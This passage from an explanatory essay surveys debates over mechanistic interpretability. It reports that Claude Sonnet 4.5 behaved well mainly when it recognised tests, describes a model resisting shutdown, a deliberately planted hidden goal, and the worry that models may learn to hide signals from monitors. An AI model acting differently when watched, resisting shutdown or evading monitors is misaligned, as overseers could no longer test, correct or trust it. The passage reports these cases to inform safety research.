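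Amodei based his optimism on recent successes, such as the Dallas and Austin circuit and the 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. But he estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so those 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. He also acknowledged a commercial interest, since Anthropic hoped interpretability would give it an advantage over competitors.

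In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent." They argued mainly that a leading model cannot be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If so short an explanation captured everything the model can do, the model would not need to be so large. A summary could cover the main patterns but would omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

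This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against explaining parts of a model, because some parts are much simpler than their size suggests. The hand-built curve detectors are an example, though they worked poorly on varied colours and textures, which is the kind of loss Hendrycks and Hiscott describe.

Their list of failed methods is less persuasive because it includes saliency maps, which come from an older line of research. A more relevant case is DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found components involved in one task, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

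Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. This approach also depends on looking inside models, so Hendrycks and Amodei disagreed mainly about the level at which to study them.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts called it "an awkward time" for the field, because successes were increasing quickly but many people still responded with scepticism or dismissal. Lee Sharkey defended the field on different grounds in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). Olah and colleagues had called it pre-paradigmatic, but Sharkey argued that it had inherited its concepts and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the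 mind. For example, finding the images that most excite a neuron is essentially what Hubel and Wiesel did with living cells in 1959.

Sharkey considers the research up to 2021 a real victory because work such as the Circuits thread showed that neural networks contain interesting structure, which many people in deep learning had doubted. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, which sparse autoencoders seemed to resolve. By 2025, Sharkey thought a second crisis had begun, and he saw the results of Smith and colleagues as the final setback that brought it on. Among other problems, researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature.

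If the field has had a paradigm all along, as this defence of the programme holds, its supporters can no longer blame slow progress on the lack of one. Sharkey also admits that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress with the same ideas. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* uses neuroscience to argue the opposite. It argues that disabling a microprocessor's parts one at a time, as ablation does in a network, would not reveal how the microprocessor works, even though researchers understand microprocessors completely.

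Sharkey suggested parameter decomposition as a way forward. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, so that no mechanism is left out, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Sharkey acknowledged that the method could not yet handle large models.

### DeepMind's move to pragmatic interpretability

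By mid-2025, Nanda had given up on fully understanding models. He said in an interview that the idea "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to give the strong guarantees some people want. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda used to see a low chance that interpretability would matter enormously, but had come to see a high chance that it would matter moderately. He now saw interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

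Nanda's judgement carries weight because he co-wrote the induction-head paper, taught much of the community and had good reason to hope for a different result. But it concerns whether anyone can fully understand a large model in time, and it doesn't count against the evidence for induction heads or any other particular circuit.

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a "strategic pivot" by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. It contrasted "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer models almost completely, with a "pragmatic" kind that starts from a safety problem. In the pragmatic kind, researchers choose a task on today's models that resembles the problem, try the simplest methods first and check whether they work. The team still welcomes exploratory projects but aims to review them after about two weeks.

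The team gave several reasons for abandoning the ambitious goal. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove one component, others often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Models that are interpretable by design seem unlikely to become cheap enough for practical use. Modern systems also use tools and reason at length, which adds complexity. These systems had also begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, which gave researchers more to study directly.

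Google DeepMind argued that the typical researcher would do more good outside ambitious work, though it did not say that such work should stop. To the question of whether the team was giving up, it answered, "In a strictly technical sense yes." The pragmatic camp was still fairly small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that it had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

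The announcement also revived complaints about the community. One long-standing critic blamed the approach's long dominance on "genius worship culture," and named Olah. Such a culture might explain why so many people worked on circuits, but it is not evidence about whether the circuits are real.

### What researchers have used to check models

The pragmatic camp's best evidence comes from cases in which researchers investigated a model's safety. The tools they used varied widely:

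| Case | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, 2025 (Amodei) | Learned features, among other tools | Several teams found it, some with help from interpretability |
| Checking Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, 2025 (Google DeepMind) | A steering vector | Measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% |
| Explaining why a model resisted being shut down, 2025 (Wiblin) | The model's written reasoning and changes to its prompt | Its instructions had confused it |
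| Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, 2026 (Yogesh) | A language model trained to describe another model's activations | Readable descriptions, which may be wrong |

The check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest success. Anthropic found no misbehaviour in its usual tests, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from its activations as it ran, the model became less aware of being tested and misbehaved.

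Google DeepMind thought it unlikely, but worth checking, that the steering vector itself contained something that caused misbehaviour. The result strengthens the case for looking inside models but not the case for reverse-engineering them, because the researchers did not need to know how the model recognised a test. Autoencoder features did no better than the steering vector.

Finding a fault deliberately trained into a model is a better example of what learned features can do. In one exercise by Marks and colleagues, researchers used autoencoders to uncover a model's hidden goal. However, they also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so Google DeepMind thought that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for these. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concluded more generally from such results that autoencoders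 are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Researchers did not need access to the model's internals to investigate the shutdown case. The model was told to finish a set of maths problems and to allow itself to be shut down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was just trying to finish the problems. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, it stopped resisting.

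None of the four results depended on a circuit of the kind described in the Circuits thread or the induction-head papers. Those papers influenced the later work mainly through the people they attracted and the habit of testing explanations by intervention. Google DeepMind similarly says that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to other problems.

### The reply from the ambitious camp

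Leo Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a few days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao is first author on OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, but he was giving a personal view. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that a fix that nobody understands may fail without warning on a future model.

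Gao argued that ambitious research does have a way to measure progress: researchers can replace parts of a model with what an explanation predicts and see whether performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them harder. He saw real progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence. Explaining behaviours of similar complexity in the weight-sparse models took only about six neurons and attention channels, although Gao conceded that those models were built to be interpretable. His next target was an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

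A score of zero leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it also supports the pessimists. One reader of Gao's essay argued that full understanding is impossible even in principle, because being certain of an explanation requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model undermines it, which means understanding the whole model. The reader also asked how the ambitious camp would differ from the pragmatic camp if it settled for explanations that are merely reliable.

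Another reader suggested in response that developers who use a simple signal to correct a model may teach it to hide that signal. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause and might be harder to evade. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* similarly asks whether pragmatic work can do more than strengthen existing safety plans, whereas ambitious work could in principle guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets what ambitious research might one day achieve against what pragmatic research has already achieved.

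*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay by Yogesh, objects that measuring progress by practical tasks may crowd out understanding. It distinguishes progress in learning how a model works from progress in improving a chosen measure. Research on internals is slower than prompting or retraining a model. Yogesh argues that if it has to compete with those methods on the same measure, the projects that survive will be those that raise the score, whether or not anyone learns from them.

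Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. It translates a model's activations into ordinary English, but Anthropic acknowledged that the translator is itself a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the translator might describe something that isn't there. Yogesh concludes that the method fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool. The second conclusion is premature, because a monitor that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if people know its error rate and check its reports.

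DeepMind had partly anticipated the general objection. Its tasks can be tests of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. A correct explanation helps with such a task, so the two ways of judging research need not conflict. But a team that reviews its projects after two weeks might well have dropped the study of curve detectors, which was supposed to take one week and took months.

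### The 2026 survey

In 2026, Barez and colleagues surveyed the field to ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They credit mechanistic interpretability with producing tools for editing the knowledge stored in a model, steering its behaviour and monitoring it. But they say that understanding of models has fallen behind their capabilities, and that the gap may widen as models grow. They are also unsure whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most important failures, which behavioural tests don't handle well. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one of many approaches to safety, and the pragmatic and ambitious camps as two of six directions within it.

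One risk they identify is false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation. Nanda gave Wiblin an example from David Bau's research group, which edited a model so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to work, since the model then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But later work suggested that the edit had drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome." The same mistake would be more serious if a developer released a model believing that its knowledge of biological weapons was gone, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to restore than to teach again.
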